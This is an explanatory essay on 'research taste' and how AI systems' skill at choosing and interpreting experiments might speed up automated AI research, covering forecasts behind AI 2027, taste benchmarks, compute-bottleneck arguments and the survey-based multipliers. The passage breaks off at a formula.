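# Research taste and the speed of automated AI research

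## What is research taste, and what is claimed for it?

Research taste is skill at deciding what to study, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now use AI systems for part of the work of building better ones, and nobody knows how much this will speed up the companies' work. Several forecasters think the speedup depends mostly on research taste. They argue that a company could make far more progress with the chips it already has if AI systems became better than the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments.

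The best-known version of the argument appeared in April 2025 in AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the reasoning behind the scenario's later stages in *Takeoff Forecast*, and much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from them.

### How research runs inside an AI company

Most research at such a company aims to get a better model from the next big training run. It starts with an idea, such as a new way to filter the training text or a change to the network's design. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists the main steps from there to a better model. Researchers design the improvement, write evaluations to judge the result, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the winning ideas into a core training run. A failure at any step can delay the whole process.

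In the typical month that Kokotajlo and Lifland sketch, most of the company's computing power goes into the big training run already under way, and the research teams share the rest. Each team does about one small training run a week, with even smaller runs in between to test and debug its code. Ideas that work at the smallest scale move to the next, the most promising get larger tests, and some eventually reach the main model. The chips are rarely idle, because one team's experiments run while another team is writing code or studying its results.

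Experiment compute, the computing power available for research experiments, is the scarce input, so each experiment takes the place of another. A team that uses a week of compute on a badly chosen run can't use that week to test a better idea. OpenAI describes compute as a gating factor for progress that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

### Taste and implementation

A sample task in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which presents a test of AI systems' research skill, shows where taste comes in. The task is not part of the test itself. The researcher has about five billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read) of raw web text in nine languages and must pick 500 million of them to train a small model. The goal is for the model to predict clean text as well as possible across all nine languages, weighted equally. The pool holds about 1.5 billion tokens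 of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu. The researcher has 40 hours on a single chip.

The first experiment in the worked example is a simple baseline for later experiments to beat. It gives every language an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens, with no filtering, which means going through the Zulu pages between four and five times. The researcher then has to decide whether to test filters or language shares first, how much repetition of the Zulu pages is acceptable, and whether a slightly better score is an improvement or luck. These decisions are matters of research taste. Writing the script that builds the selection, launching the training run and watching it for crashes is experiment implementation.

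Kokotajlo and Lifland make nearly the same distinction, between "experiment selection" and "experiment implementation". They expected AI systems to master implementation first, because examples of code are plentiful and it is easier to check whether a program works than whether an experiment was worth running. Owen (2024) had already interviewed eight working researchers for *Automation of AI R&D*, and all eight expected automation over the following five years to centre on tasks like coding and debugging, and people to keep forming hypotheses and analysing results. Owen reports that high-level planning took up relatively little of their time, but that a project's productivity depended on it.

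Two years later, the coding half of that prediction seems to have come true, and rather early. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's AI, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged as of May that year. It counts taste and judgement as a human advantage "for now", such as picking the problems that matter, knowing which results to trust and recognising when to give up on an approach. As of September 2026, people at OpenAI also still judged which ideas and results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that its coding agents produced. That fraction is weak evidence about who makes the decisions, though, because a decision takes far fewer words than a program.

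The line between taste and implementation is blurry. Kokotajlo and Lifland credit fast AI coders with stopping experiments as soon as the results are clear, and with designing more complex experiments that vary several things at once. Both save compute, and both seem to need some judgement as well as labour. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a catalogue of more than sixty tasks that make up research at a leading AI company, splits the work that calls for taste into especially narrow tasks because people disagree about that work. One is deciding whether to scale up a particular recipe for the later stages of training.

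### Three definitions that do not match

Kokotajlo and Lifland define experiment selection as coming up with ideas for experiments, prioritizing them and interpreting the results. Elsewhere in the same forecast, they describe taste as, roughly, how fast a researcher learns from experiments. Choosing the larger problem is at most implicit in these descriptions. It became explicit only in the forecast's successor, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which includes setting research directions in taste.

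*TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025), an early attempt to test AI systems for taste, defines it much more broadly, as any good judgement that guides a researcher through an open-ended decision with no obvious way to find the right answer. The paper divides taste into strategic and tactical. Strategic taste is choosing what to pursue, which includes selecting a problem and noticing when an odd result deserves investigation. Tactical taste is choosing how to pursue it, by designing experiments that can tell one hypothesis from another and by making sense of ambiguous results.

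Jaffe and Sherburn divide research taste into three parts: picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting their results. Their test leaves out the first part by fixing the problem in advance. The AI system under test proposes experiments and reads the reports, while a separate coding agent does all the implementation. They call the remaining skill, designing experiments and interpreting results, experimental taste.

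| Skill | Kokotajlo and Lifland | Mahajan and colleagues | Jaffe and Sherburn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a problem | Not named | Definition and test | Definition only |
| Noticing an odd result worth pursuing | Not named | Definition only | Not named |
| Choosing the next experiment | Definition only | Not named separately | Definition and test |
| Designing an experiment in detail | Not named | Definition only | Definition and test |
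| Interpreting results | Definition only | Definition only | Definition and test |

The two tests measure very different skills. Mahajan and colleagues showed AI models pairs of project ideas taken from published papers and asked which to pursue, or which would gather citations faster. A model can answer that without designing an experiment. The test by Jaffe and Sherburn doesn't require a model to judge whether the problem was worth solving. The same system could be good at one skill and poor at the other, so the poor results of late-2025 models on the first test don't conflict with a 2026 model beating human experts on the second. The two results also don't show how fast AI taste improved in between.

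This also matters for forecasts, because the AI Futures Model treats taste as a single quantity that includes the choice of research directions. To use their measurement in the model, Jaffe and Sherburn had to assume that the skills they did not measure improve at the same rate as the skills they did measure. They warn that their extrapolation is too fast if problem choice improves more slowly. Mahajan and colleagues list the relation between tactical and strategic taste as an open question.

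### The forecasters' terms

Software progress is improvement in algorithms and data that makes AI more capable with the same computing power. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden use "software" for every source of AI progress other than additional compute, including the tools and programs built around a finished model. They describe two inputs to software progress, the thinking that goes into better algorithms and the compute for experiments to test them.

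Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Forecasters use it as a single measure of how capable AI systems are. A company that triples its training compute and doubles its software efficiency raises its effective compute sixfold.

The progress multiplier is how many times faster software progress is with AI help than with human researchers alone. If one week with AI help yields what five weeks would have yielded without it, the multiplier is 5. The multiplier applies only to software. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current AI progress to growth in training compute, so by their estimate a large multiplier speeds up overall AI progress by only about half as much.

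Forecasters use milestones to describe future AI progress. One is the automated coder, an AI that can do all the coding work of an AI company. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point where a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AI 2027 used a more demanding milestone, the superhuman coder. To reach it, a company must be able to use 5% of its compute to run thirty times as many coding agents as it has researchers, with each agent completing coding tasks thirty times faster than the company's best coder.

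A superhuman AI researcher matches the best human researcher in taste as well as coding, so human researchers are no longer needed. The 2025 scenario again required thirty times the speed and thirty times the numbers. The AI Futures Project later dropped both requirements, so the two forecasts' dates for this milestone refer to different things.

A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the best human researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the median researcher at the same company, measured on a log scale. If the best researcher's work is worth three times the median researcher's, the AI's work must be worth nine times (three times three) the best researcher's. Artificial superintelligence meets the same standard across virtually all cognitive tasks, compared with the best and median professionals.

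### The claim

The claim starts from a company that has just automated its coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that writing code now goes about a hundred times faster. Research speeds up much less, because experiments take as long to run as before and somebody still has to think about the results. A team that used to spend half of each week coding and half waiting for its runs would get through its cycle a little less than twice as fast. A company can do better by moving chips quickly to its most urgent project, shrinking its experiments and catching bugs before they waste a run, and the two forecasters guess that research would go five times faster overall. But they expect sharply diminishing returns after that, as chip supply and the time each experiment takes become the limits.

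Past that point, further speed has to come from running better experiments, and the forecasters think AI systems will eventually choose experiments better than any person can. The AI Futures Project expects that if AI ever improves itself at an accelerating pace through software alone, better taste will be the main cause, and additional coding skill will matter less and less.

1. Taste multiplies progress. In the view of Kokotajlo and Lifland, a company that picks experiments several times as valuable gets several times the progress, whatever happens to the rest of the research process. Some critics reply that the amount of experiment compute matters far more than the quality of the people, or machines, deciding how to use it.

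2. Human researchers differ widely in taste. The two forecasters infer this from conversations with researchers, from a small survey and from the very high pay of top researchers. If everyone at a company judged about equally well, an AI that matched the best of them would add little by its judgement.

3. AI systems are catching up with the best researchers, or have already passed them. This was a forecast in 2025. There are now tests that bear on it, each covering part of the skill.

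4. AI taste can go far beyond the human range. Kokotajlo and Lifland see no sign that taste levels off among the best researchers, and no reason to think that human beings are near the limits of intelligence. They describe their reasoning about where the ceiling lies as highly speculative.

If the first link fails, the other three hardly matter. If only the fourth fails, a company still gets a one-time gain from having thousands of tireless researchers as good as its best one. The most dramatic forecasts, in which AI goes from automated coder to superintelligence within about a year, depend heavily on the fourth link.

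One can also expect rapid acceleration without making taste so central. Anthropic argues that most AI progress is incremental, as researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. On that view, people could keep choosing the direction while AI does everything else, and progress would still compound even if AI never acquired good taste. But Anthropic also says in the same article that research progress depends mostly on how fast a company can run experiments and how many it can run at once. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that capacity to run short.

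## How could better choice of experiments yield more progress from the same compute?

A company that can't run more experiments can still make more progress by wasting fewer of them. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) notes that many promising ideas in AI research fail, and that researchers can only find out which ones by implementing them. According to *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), AI research agents also spend a large share of their time and compute on experiments they later discard, and a bad early choice wastes more because later experiments build on it.

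Suppose a team has a list of 100 experiments, each of which needs one unit of compute, and ten of them would improve the model. If the team could recognise and skip half of the 90 failures without dropping any of the good ones, it would get the same ten improvements using 55 units instead of 100. That is about 1.8 times as much progress per unit of compute.

### Skipping runs and stopping them early

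A researcher has to predict an experiment's result to recognise a failure in advance. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that an accurate prediction makes the run unnecessary, which frees compute for experiments whose outcomes are uncertain. Researchers can choose among these by value of information, which is how much better a decision they can expect to make with the result than without it. The best experiment by this measure isn't always the one most likely to succeed.

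Suppose a proposed change will either raise a model's score by 10 points or lower it by 10, and the team has to decide whether to adopt it. If the chances are even, the team gains nothing on average by deciding without a test. With a test, it adopts the change only if it works, and gains 5 points on average. If the team is already 95% sure the change works, it would gain 9 points on average by adopting it untested, and a test would raise that to 9.5. The same test is worth 5 points in the first case and half a point in the second.

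In *You Can't Skip Exploration*, Oliver Sourbut describes taste as "a learned feel for value of information". One proposal is to teach it to AI systems directly. A company would train a model to predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, large and small, and check each prediction against what happened, which would give the model more practice than any human researcher gets. The company would then run the experiments with the highest predicted value of information and skip those whose results the model could already predict.

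A wrong prediction can waste a run, or lead a team to skip a good one. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a simple statistical method predicted that a variant of Muon, an algorithm for adjusting a model's weights during training, would improve a small language model. Similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere. But this model's training recipe already used Muon, and the variant made the model worse. A language model that read a description of the recipe predicted the loss almost exactly.

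Failures also use less compute if somebody stops them early. If each of the 90 failures in the example becomes obvious a fifth of the way through, stopping them there cuts the total compute from 100 units to 28. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that even medium-sized experiments at leading companies commonly run overnight with nobody watching. Some changes start badly and pull ahead later, so a researcher watching the run also has to judge which poor starts will last.

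Jaffe and Sherburn found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 put several training runs into one experiment and rarely abandoned an idea halfway, while experts usually tested one change at a time. When the researchers made another Anthropic model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran, it often wrote down numerical predictions beforehand and listed the conditions under which it would stop a run. It seemed to use compute better, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out no effect.

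Skipping and stopping overlap. A team that does both in the example pays 19 units, which makes it 5.3 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains of 1.8 and 3.6 would suggest 6.5, but nobody can save compute by stopping a run that never started. This matters for forecasts that multiply many such gains together. For an AI that has automated coding, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed the following speedups:

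| Source of speedup | Guess |
| --- | --- |
| Moving compute quickly to the most urgent project | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 |
| Catching bugs, stopping early and using chips more fully | 1.2 to 2 |
| Running more complex experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots that copies of one AI share | 0.8 to 1 |

Together these factors came to about 5.8. When they used the same method for a superhuman AI researcher, with further factors for better taste, they got 417. They thought that was too high and instead forecast 25, using other methods that relied mainly on surveys. Overlap between the factors probably explains part of the gap.

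### Small experiments and noisy results

A team can also test an idea on a much smaller model. If each test uses a hundredth of the compute, the team can try a hundred ideas with the compute needed for one full-size test. This helps only if the results hold at full size, which they sometimes do. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites developers who accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) from models that used a thousandth of the compute. But a team can't tell from small experiments alone whether their results carry over, so somebody has to check at a larger scale.

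Better design can make small experiments much more informative. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models of 4 to 34 million parameters could be used to forecast the performance of models of up to 268 million. The accuracy of the forecasts depended mostly on how thoroughly the researchers had tuned the training settings, such as the learning rate. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, there was no usable pattern. With 64 the pattern was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it gave an accurate forecast. Small models are more sensitive to these settings than large ones. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

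The extra tuning takes little compute, because a model of 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on a single chip. A researcher who knows this can learn from small runs that would mislead a less careful one. Lourie and colleagues still warn that small errors compound in forecasts far beyond the sizes tested, and their largest model was tiny by commercial standards.

Some ideas help only in large models, so no amount of tuning will reveal their benefit in small ones. One example, from Josephson (2025), *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, is multi-query attention, a way to save memory. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so it looked unimportant. It became valuable later, as models grew. Josephson's team also tested three improvements that do work at small scale, and together they cut the compute needed for a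 model of 165 million parameters by a factor of about 3.5. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cuts compute by a factor of 10 to 50, but only at large scale. Josephson estimates that such scale-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the historical gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also concludes that a company may have to commit a lot of compute before it can recognise the most important improvements.

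The research group Forethought is more optimistic. Its paper *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) notes that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The world can therefore run fewer experiments at close to full size than it could ten years ago, yet algorithms have kept improving. Josephson replies that the "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which is probably enough to reveal many scale-dependent gains. If that is right, the past decade is poor evidence about progress on a fixed supply of chips, because mid-sized experiments kept growing during that time.

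Researchers also waste compute when they mistake luck for progress. Two runs of the same experiment rarely give the same score. If a team tries twenty changes that have no effect, the best will typically score about 1.8 standard deviations above their average by chance. If the team trusts that score, it adopts a useless change and may spend weeks building on it. Running every experiment four times would halve the random error in the average scores but use four times as much compute, so the team has to decide which results are worth checking.

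The strongest human experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's test used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied from run to run, and afterwards ignored any gain from a single run that was smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, the number that determines the random elements of a run.

### Choosing from a pool of experiments

None of these savings change the good experiments themselves. In the first example, even a team with perfect foresight would have to run the ten experiments that work, so it could be at most ten times as efficient as a team that runs the whole list. To do better, it would need more valuable experiments.

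Lifland tried to model this choice in early 2024. The notes for the simulation, *Pseudocode for the model*, describe a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. Each has a running time, a demand on researchers' time and an expected improvement in software efficiency. All three follow lognormal distributions, so a few experiments are worth far more than the rest. Ten teams work through the pool, each with up to three experiments under way.

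In Kokotajlo and Lifland's model, a team with taste T draws T experiments at random and runs the one with the largest efficiency gain per unit of the researchers' time. With T = 1, the choice is random. Each finished experiment multiplies the company's software efficiency, which makes its AI more capable and speeds up every part of later research except running experiments. All teams have the same taste, and they ignore how long an experiment runs when choosing. The notes describing the model are unfinished, and Kokotajlo and Lifland say they never found time to explore it in detail.

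The benefit of a high T depends on how much experiments differ in value. For example, if we ignore time and assume that the logarithm of an experiment's value has a standard deviation of 1, about two-thirds of experiments are worth between 0.37 and 2.7 times the median. The best of 10 random draws is typically worth about 4.5 times the median, the best of 100 about 12 times and the best of 1,000 about 24 times. Each tenfold increase in T multiplies the value by less than the one before.

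Lifland's teams perfectly judge every experiment they draw, but real researchers often make mistakes. Let r be the correlation between the judged and the true logarithm of an experiment's value, where r = 0 is guessing and r = 1 is perfect judgement. The candidate that looks best out of 100 typically looks about 2.5 standard deviations better than average. Only a fraction r of that advantage is real, so the candidate's true value is typically about e to the power 2.5r times the median. That is 1.9 times the median at r = 0.25, 3.5 times at r = 0.5 and 12 times at r = 1. The next table covers other numbers of candidates.

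| Judgement | Best-looking of 10 | Best-looking of 100 | Best-looking of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r = 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| r = 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| r = 1 | 4.5 | 12 | 24 |

More ideas hardly help a poor judge. At r = 0.25, going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises the typical gain by only about half, whereas with perfect judgement it rises more than fivefold. An AI system that can produce thousands of plausible proposals therefore gets little from them unless it can also tell which are good. The table slightly overstates the advantage of good judgement, because a blind chooser sometimes gets lucky, and over many experiments those lucky picks raise the average. With 100 candidates, perfect judgement yields about 8 times the gain of blind choice on average, rather than 12 times.

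Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with real experiments. They knew the results of sixteen changes to a small language model's training and asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to choose three without seeing those results. They scored each set of three by how far its best change fell short of the best of all sixteen, in bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Random choice fell short by 0.0132 on average, and Opus 5 by 0.0028. After reading records of earlier experiments on the same model, Opus 5 fell short by 0.0007.

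The benefit was smaller over a longer search. With 24 picks over eight rounds, records from the same model raised the best improvement found by 15.8%, and records from other models by 11.6%. The illustration would suggest a much larger benefit. Similar records had raised the rank correlation between predicted and real gains from 0.62 to 0.90, which under the formula would double the improvement. One likely reason for the gap is that 24 picks give even a mediocre judge several chances to find something good. Real changes to a working recipe may also differ less in value than the illustration assumes.

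A fixed pool of experiments limits what even perfect judgement can achieve. The best of the 10,000 experiments in the illustration is typically worth about 45 times the median, and a team can only run it once. If the company can run 100 experiments from the pool, a perfect judge's picks will be worth about 15 times the median on average. Only about one in every few hundred billion experiments would be worth 1,000 times the median. This limit matters because Kokotajlo and Lifland think AI could eventually exceed the best human taste by a factor of 1,000 or more.

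Only better candidates or a wider spread of values can raise the ceiling. Doubling the value of every candidate doubles the value of the best one, but a wider spread has a much larger effect. With a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the best of 100 candidates is typically worth nearly 140 times the median instead of 12 times.

In practice, the pool of experiments changes as the research proceeds. Each result suggests new experiments and improves the researcher's judgement of those already in it, as the records did for Opus 5. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore distinguish running for longer from running on more chips. A longer project allows more rounds of learning, while extra chips only allow more experiments in each round.

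### The objection from Amdahl's law

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one step of a process can speed up the whole only as far as the remaining steps allow. If a team spends half of each week waiting for its runs, faster coding alone can't quite double its pace. Critics apply this to forecasts in which AI makes research hundreds of times faster. They argue that some task, such as gathering data from people, will always resist automation and will limit how fast research can go.

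Kokotajlo and Lifland answered the objection in their forecast by imagining an AI that chooses experiments far better than any person but doesn't implement them any faster. They argue that even if implementation takes half of the researchers' time, progress could more than double because the experiments are better. They base their claim that experiments N times as valuable multiply progress by N on this reasoning.

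Suppose each round of research takes a company a week of coding and a week of running experiments. If it chooses experiments that each yield three times the improvement, it makes three times the progress in the same two weeks. Amdahl's law doesn't limit this gain, because it applies to how fast a company can do a fixed piece of work, and this company is doing different work.

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman objects that besides good choices and fast implementation, AI research involves collecting data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and much else. In the discussion below the article, he imagines 200 activities that each make up at least 0.1% of the work. AI is vastly better than people at 150 of them, moderately better at 40 and no better at the other ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most a hundred times faster.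 Newman allows that excellent choices of experiment could make up for some of this.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that a superhuman AI researcher by definition has no such weak spots. Greenblatt compared AI research with pure mathematics, which needs almost no compute, and argued that a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all thinking a thousand times faster, would surely speed mathematics up more than a thousandfold. Greenblatt therefore thought the main question about AI research was how much more a better researcher could get from the same compute, and guessed that much better taste and perfect implementation could make that compute more than a hundred times as useful.

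Newman largely accepted this. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone, because Newman had misunderstood how broadly the forecast defined the milestones. Newman still doubted that the forecast's speedups were possible with nearly fixed supplies of compute, human experts and real-world data, and wanted to know how much more an AI with superhuman taste could learn from each experiment.

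So the reply holds if the value of an experiment can rise N-fold. Small values of N look achievable. In the illustration with 100 candidates, improving judgement from r = 0.25 to r = 0.5 nearly doubles the typical gain. No judge could get a hundredfold gain from that pool, since that would require much better candidates or a much wider spread.

Choosing experiments better helps less when the company can't avoid a large run. Suppose each improvement takes 20 days of small experiments and then a 10-day run at large scale to confirm it. If the company chooses the small experiments ten times better, they take 2 days instead of 20. The total falls from 30 days to 12, so the company goes 2.5 times faster. It can't go more than three times faster this way, because each improvement still needs the 10-day run. It could escape this limit by confirming many improvements in one large run, or by finding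 bigger improvements. But if the best ideas can be recognized only at full scale, as Josephson argues, the small experiments may not reveal which ideas deserve the large run.

A lack of data from outside the company can limit progress in the same way. If a model needs medical records that nobody has collected yet, choosing better experiments won't produce them sooner. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect synthetic data, which AI systems generate, to ease this problem.

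*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that one input can hold back the rest to the extent that the others can't replace it. Forethought uses a standard economic formula in which the pace of software progress is Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ). K is compute, L is the thinking that goes into research, and ρ measures how well one can replace the other. When ρ is negative and compute stays fixed at 1, even unlimited thinking can't raise the pace above 2^(−1/ρ) times today's. An estimate from American manufacturing, ρ = −0.4, gives a limit of about 6. Forethought considers values between −0.2 and 0 more likely for AI research, which would put the limit at 32 or higher. It also objects that the economic estimates measure the effect of more workers, while AI researchers would also be smarter.

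The two sides in effect put taste in different places in this formula. If taste is a form of thinking, it belongs in L and the limit applies to it. If taste makes every experiment N times as valuable, it works like N times as much compute, and the limit rises N-fold. Jaffe and Sherburn define experimental taste as a multiplier on compute, but their tasks fit on a single chip and don't need a large run to confirm the results.

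Historical data don't settle the matter either. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two models to 2014 to 2024 data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Researchers and compute could replace each other fairly well in the basic model, but not in the second, which accounted for the growing size of the most advanced AI systems.

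## How have forecasters measured taste against the range of human researchers?

Taste has no natural unit, so forecasters measure it against people. They estimate how much more progress the best researchers at a leading AI company get from its compute than the median researchers do, then ask how many steps of that size an AI might improve by. The forecasters behind AI 2027 built two such scales. The first, from April 2025, relies on one ratio that they got by asking friends. The second, the AI Futures Model of December 2025, puts all researchers and AI systems on the same bell curve.

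### The survey behind AI 2027

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how many times faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person than if everyone were as good as its median person. Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected an answer of about 4. The median answer was 6.25 for research as a whole and 3.25 for experiment selection alone. If the speedup from experiment selection multiplies with the speedup from engineering and everything else, the latter is about 1.9.

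Both imaginary companies have the same compute, so the answers should account for the time people spend waiting for chips. A ratio of 3.25 means 3.25 times the progress, and the difference in underlying skill could be larger.

The ratio also depends on which median one uses. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median researcher at a leading company has at least 3 times, and possibly 10 times, the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide. Relative to the worldwide median, the best person at such a company would therefore score about 10 to 33 instead of 3.25. We can't place an AI that beats "experts" on this scale without knowing where those experts fall on it.

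Eight answers give only a rough estimate of a median. If the eight people were a random sample of the companies' staff, there would be about a 93% chance that the true median lay between the second-lowest and second-highest answers, which might be far apart. They weren't a random sample, though, and friends of two people who expect very fast AI progress may well share some of their views. In December 2025 the forecasters added a notice that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, because there isn't enough evidence to do without it.

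Forecasters also cite the pay of top researchers, which is hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* puts annual pay at about $50,000 for a postdoc and more than $30 million for a superstar, and calls the idea that superstars are simply far better the "naive explanation" for the gap.

### How a superhuman AI researcher got a multiplier of 25

Kokotajlo and Lifland first used the survey to estimate how much a superhuman AI researcher would speed up software progress. Their definition of this AI includes 30-fold speed and 30-fold numbers, but they started with a simpler case in which the company's human researchers all become 30 times faster and its compute stays the same. Then they changed one assumption at a time until the case matched the AI in their definition.

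A researcher who thinks 30 times faster has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thinking. The forecasters used informal polls to estimate how much this would slow research. In a Slack poll of AI safety researchers, the median answer was that somebody with a tenth of the usual compute would work at 60% of the usual pace. The six answers ranged from 20% to 100%, and two came from one person, who answered separately for theoretical and experimental work.

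Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that researchers at leading companies depend more on compute than the Slack group does, so they lowered the 60% figure to 40%. The Slack group expected ten times as much compute to make them only 18% faster. In a larger Twitter poll with 185 answers, more than a third of respondents expected it to more than double their speed.

If a tenth of the compute cuts the pace to 40%, then by the same rule a thirtieth cuts it to 0.4^(log 30 / log 10). They give this as 22%, which makes the company 30 × 0.22 = 6.6 times as fast, and they round that to 7. The formula actually gives 26%, or a speedup of 7.7. This error matters much less than the choice of 40%. The speedup would have been 14 with the poll's median answer of 60%, 2.8 with its lowest answer, and 30 with its highest. Lifland would also have raised the 7 to about 10, because AI systems don't need to sleep, but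 Kokotajlo preferred to leave it at 7.

The forecasters next guessed a factor of 3 for the extra researchers. Thirty times as many people can't do thirty times as much with the same chips, but they can watch every run and stop it early, think harder about each design, and work on theory or other topics that need little compute.

The factor for quality comes from the survey of eight friends. Its figure of 6.25 is the ratio of progress at a company of best people to progress at a company of median people. Real companies already have some of their best people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a real company is halfway between the two on a log scale. It would then make √6.25 = 2.5 times the progress of the all-median company, and replacing everybody with the best would multiply progress by 2.5 again.

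Finally, the AI researchers would mostly be copies of one another and share blind spots. The forecasters "wildly guess" that this would cut progress to between 25% and 95% of what it would otherwise be. On a log scale, the midpoint of that range is about 50%.

| Change to the company | Factor | Basis | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everybody works 30 times faster on the same compute | 7 | Informal polls | 7 |
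| There are 30 times as many researchers | 3 | Brainstorming | 21 |
| Everybody is as good as the best | 2.5 | Survey of eight friends | 52.5 |
| Everybody is nearly the same | About 0.5 | Guess | 26 |

When they ran the numbers with uncertainty on each step, they got 26, with a 90% interval from 8 to 139.

A second calculation gave almost the same answer. It started from an earlier survey, in March 2024, that asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine 30 copies of each colleague, all working 30 times as fast. Their estimates of overall AI progress ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times the current pace, with an average of about 5 on a log scale. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled that average because they attribute only half of AI progress to software, then multiplied it by 2.5 because the AI researchers would all be as good as the best. This gave 24, and they settled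 on 25.

They found the agreement surprising, but both calculations use the same factor of 2.5 for better researchers. Dividing it out leaves a factor of about 10 in each for speed and numbers. The agreement therefore supports the estimate of how much a company would gain from faster and more numerous researchers, but not the estimate of how much it would gain from better ones.

The same five people also estimated several sources of speedup one by one, such as debugging experiments in advance and running smaller ones. Their separate estimates multiply to about 14, almost three times their direct estimate of the overall speedup. This casts some doubt on the first calculation, which also multiplies separate guesses.

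### From 25 to 250

By definition, a superintelligent AI researcher is two median-to-best steps above the best human researcher. For the size of a step, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the survey's answer for experiment selection, 3.25, instead of the 6.25 for research as a whole, because they thought engineering might no longer be the constraint by then. Two steps are worth 3.25 × 3.25, or about 10.6. Multiplying that by 25 gives 264, which they rounded to 250.

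Because the forecast squares the ratio, a modest error in the survey becomes a large error in the result.

| Taste of the best researcher relative to the median | Value of two steps | Multiplier for a superintelligent AI researcher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 56 |
| 2 | 4 | 100 |
| 3.25 (median answer for experiment selection) | 10.6 | 264 |
| 6.25 (median answer for all research skills) | 39 | 977 |

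The table keeps the starting value of 25 fixed, which makes the forecast look more robust than it is. The 25 already includes a factor of 2.5 for quality from the same survey. If the best researchers were only 1.5 times as good as the median in every way, the quality factor would be √1.5, or about 1.2, and the 25 would fall to about 12. Two steps of 1.5 would raise this to 28, a ninth of the published figure.

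Squaring also assumes that the second and third steps are worth as much as the first. All eight friends compared people they could have worked with, so the survey provides no evidence about anything above that range. The forecasters still used the same factor of 10 again as the starting point for their multiplier of 2,000 for artificial superintelligence.

### Researchers on a bell curve

AI 2027 also placed AI systems below the best researcher, but only roughly. The forecasters assumed that the value of researchers' work follows a lognormal distribution, and that the first superhuman coder would have taste at about the 25th percentile of the company's staff. They knew that the lognormal distribution fitted the lower half badly, but ignored this for lack of time. Companies try not to hire anybody below a certain standard, and judging by salaries, the worst researcher is much closer to the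 median than the best one is.

In the AI Futures Model, the median researcher has a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7, fairly close to the survey's 3.25. The logarithm of taste is normally distributed in the model. The 99.9th percentile is 3.09 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by 3.7^(1/3.09), or about 1.53. A researcher at the 90th percentile therefore has a taste of 1.7, and one at the 25th percentile has a taste of 0.75.

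If the best human researcher is at the 99.9th percentile, a superintelligent AI researcher is three times as far from the median, at about 9.3 standard deviations. Taste increases by a factor of 3.7 over each third of that distance, so the AI's taste is about 51 times that of the median researcher and nearly 14 times that of the best. Percentiles aren't meaningful this far from the median, because no human population could contain such a person by chance.

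The best of a thousand researchers would be at roughly the 99.9th percentile. But people who compare the best and median researchers at their company may have a smaller group in mind. The best of a hundred is typically only about 2.5 standard deviations above the median. If that person is 3.7 times as good as the median, each standard deviation multiplies taste by 1.69 instead of 1.53, and three standard deviations multiply it by 4.8 instead of 3.6.

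This matters because AI systems in the model gain standard deviations at a steady rate:

z = a + b × log₂(E)

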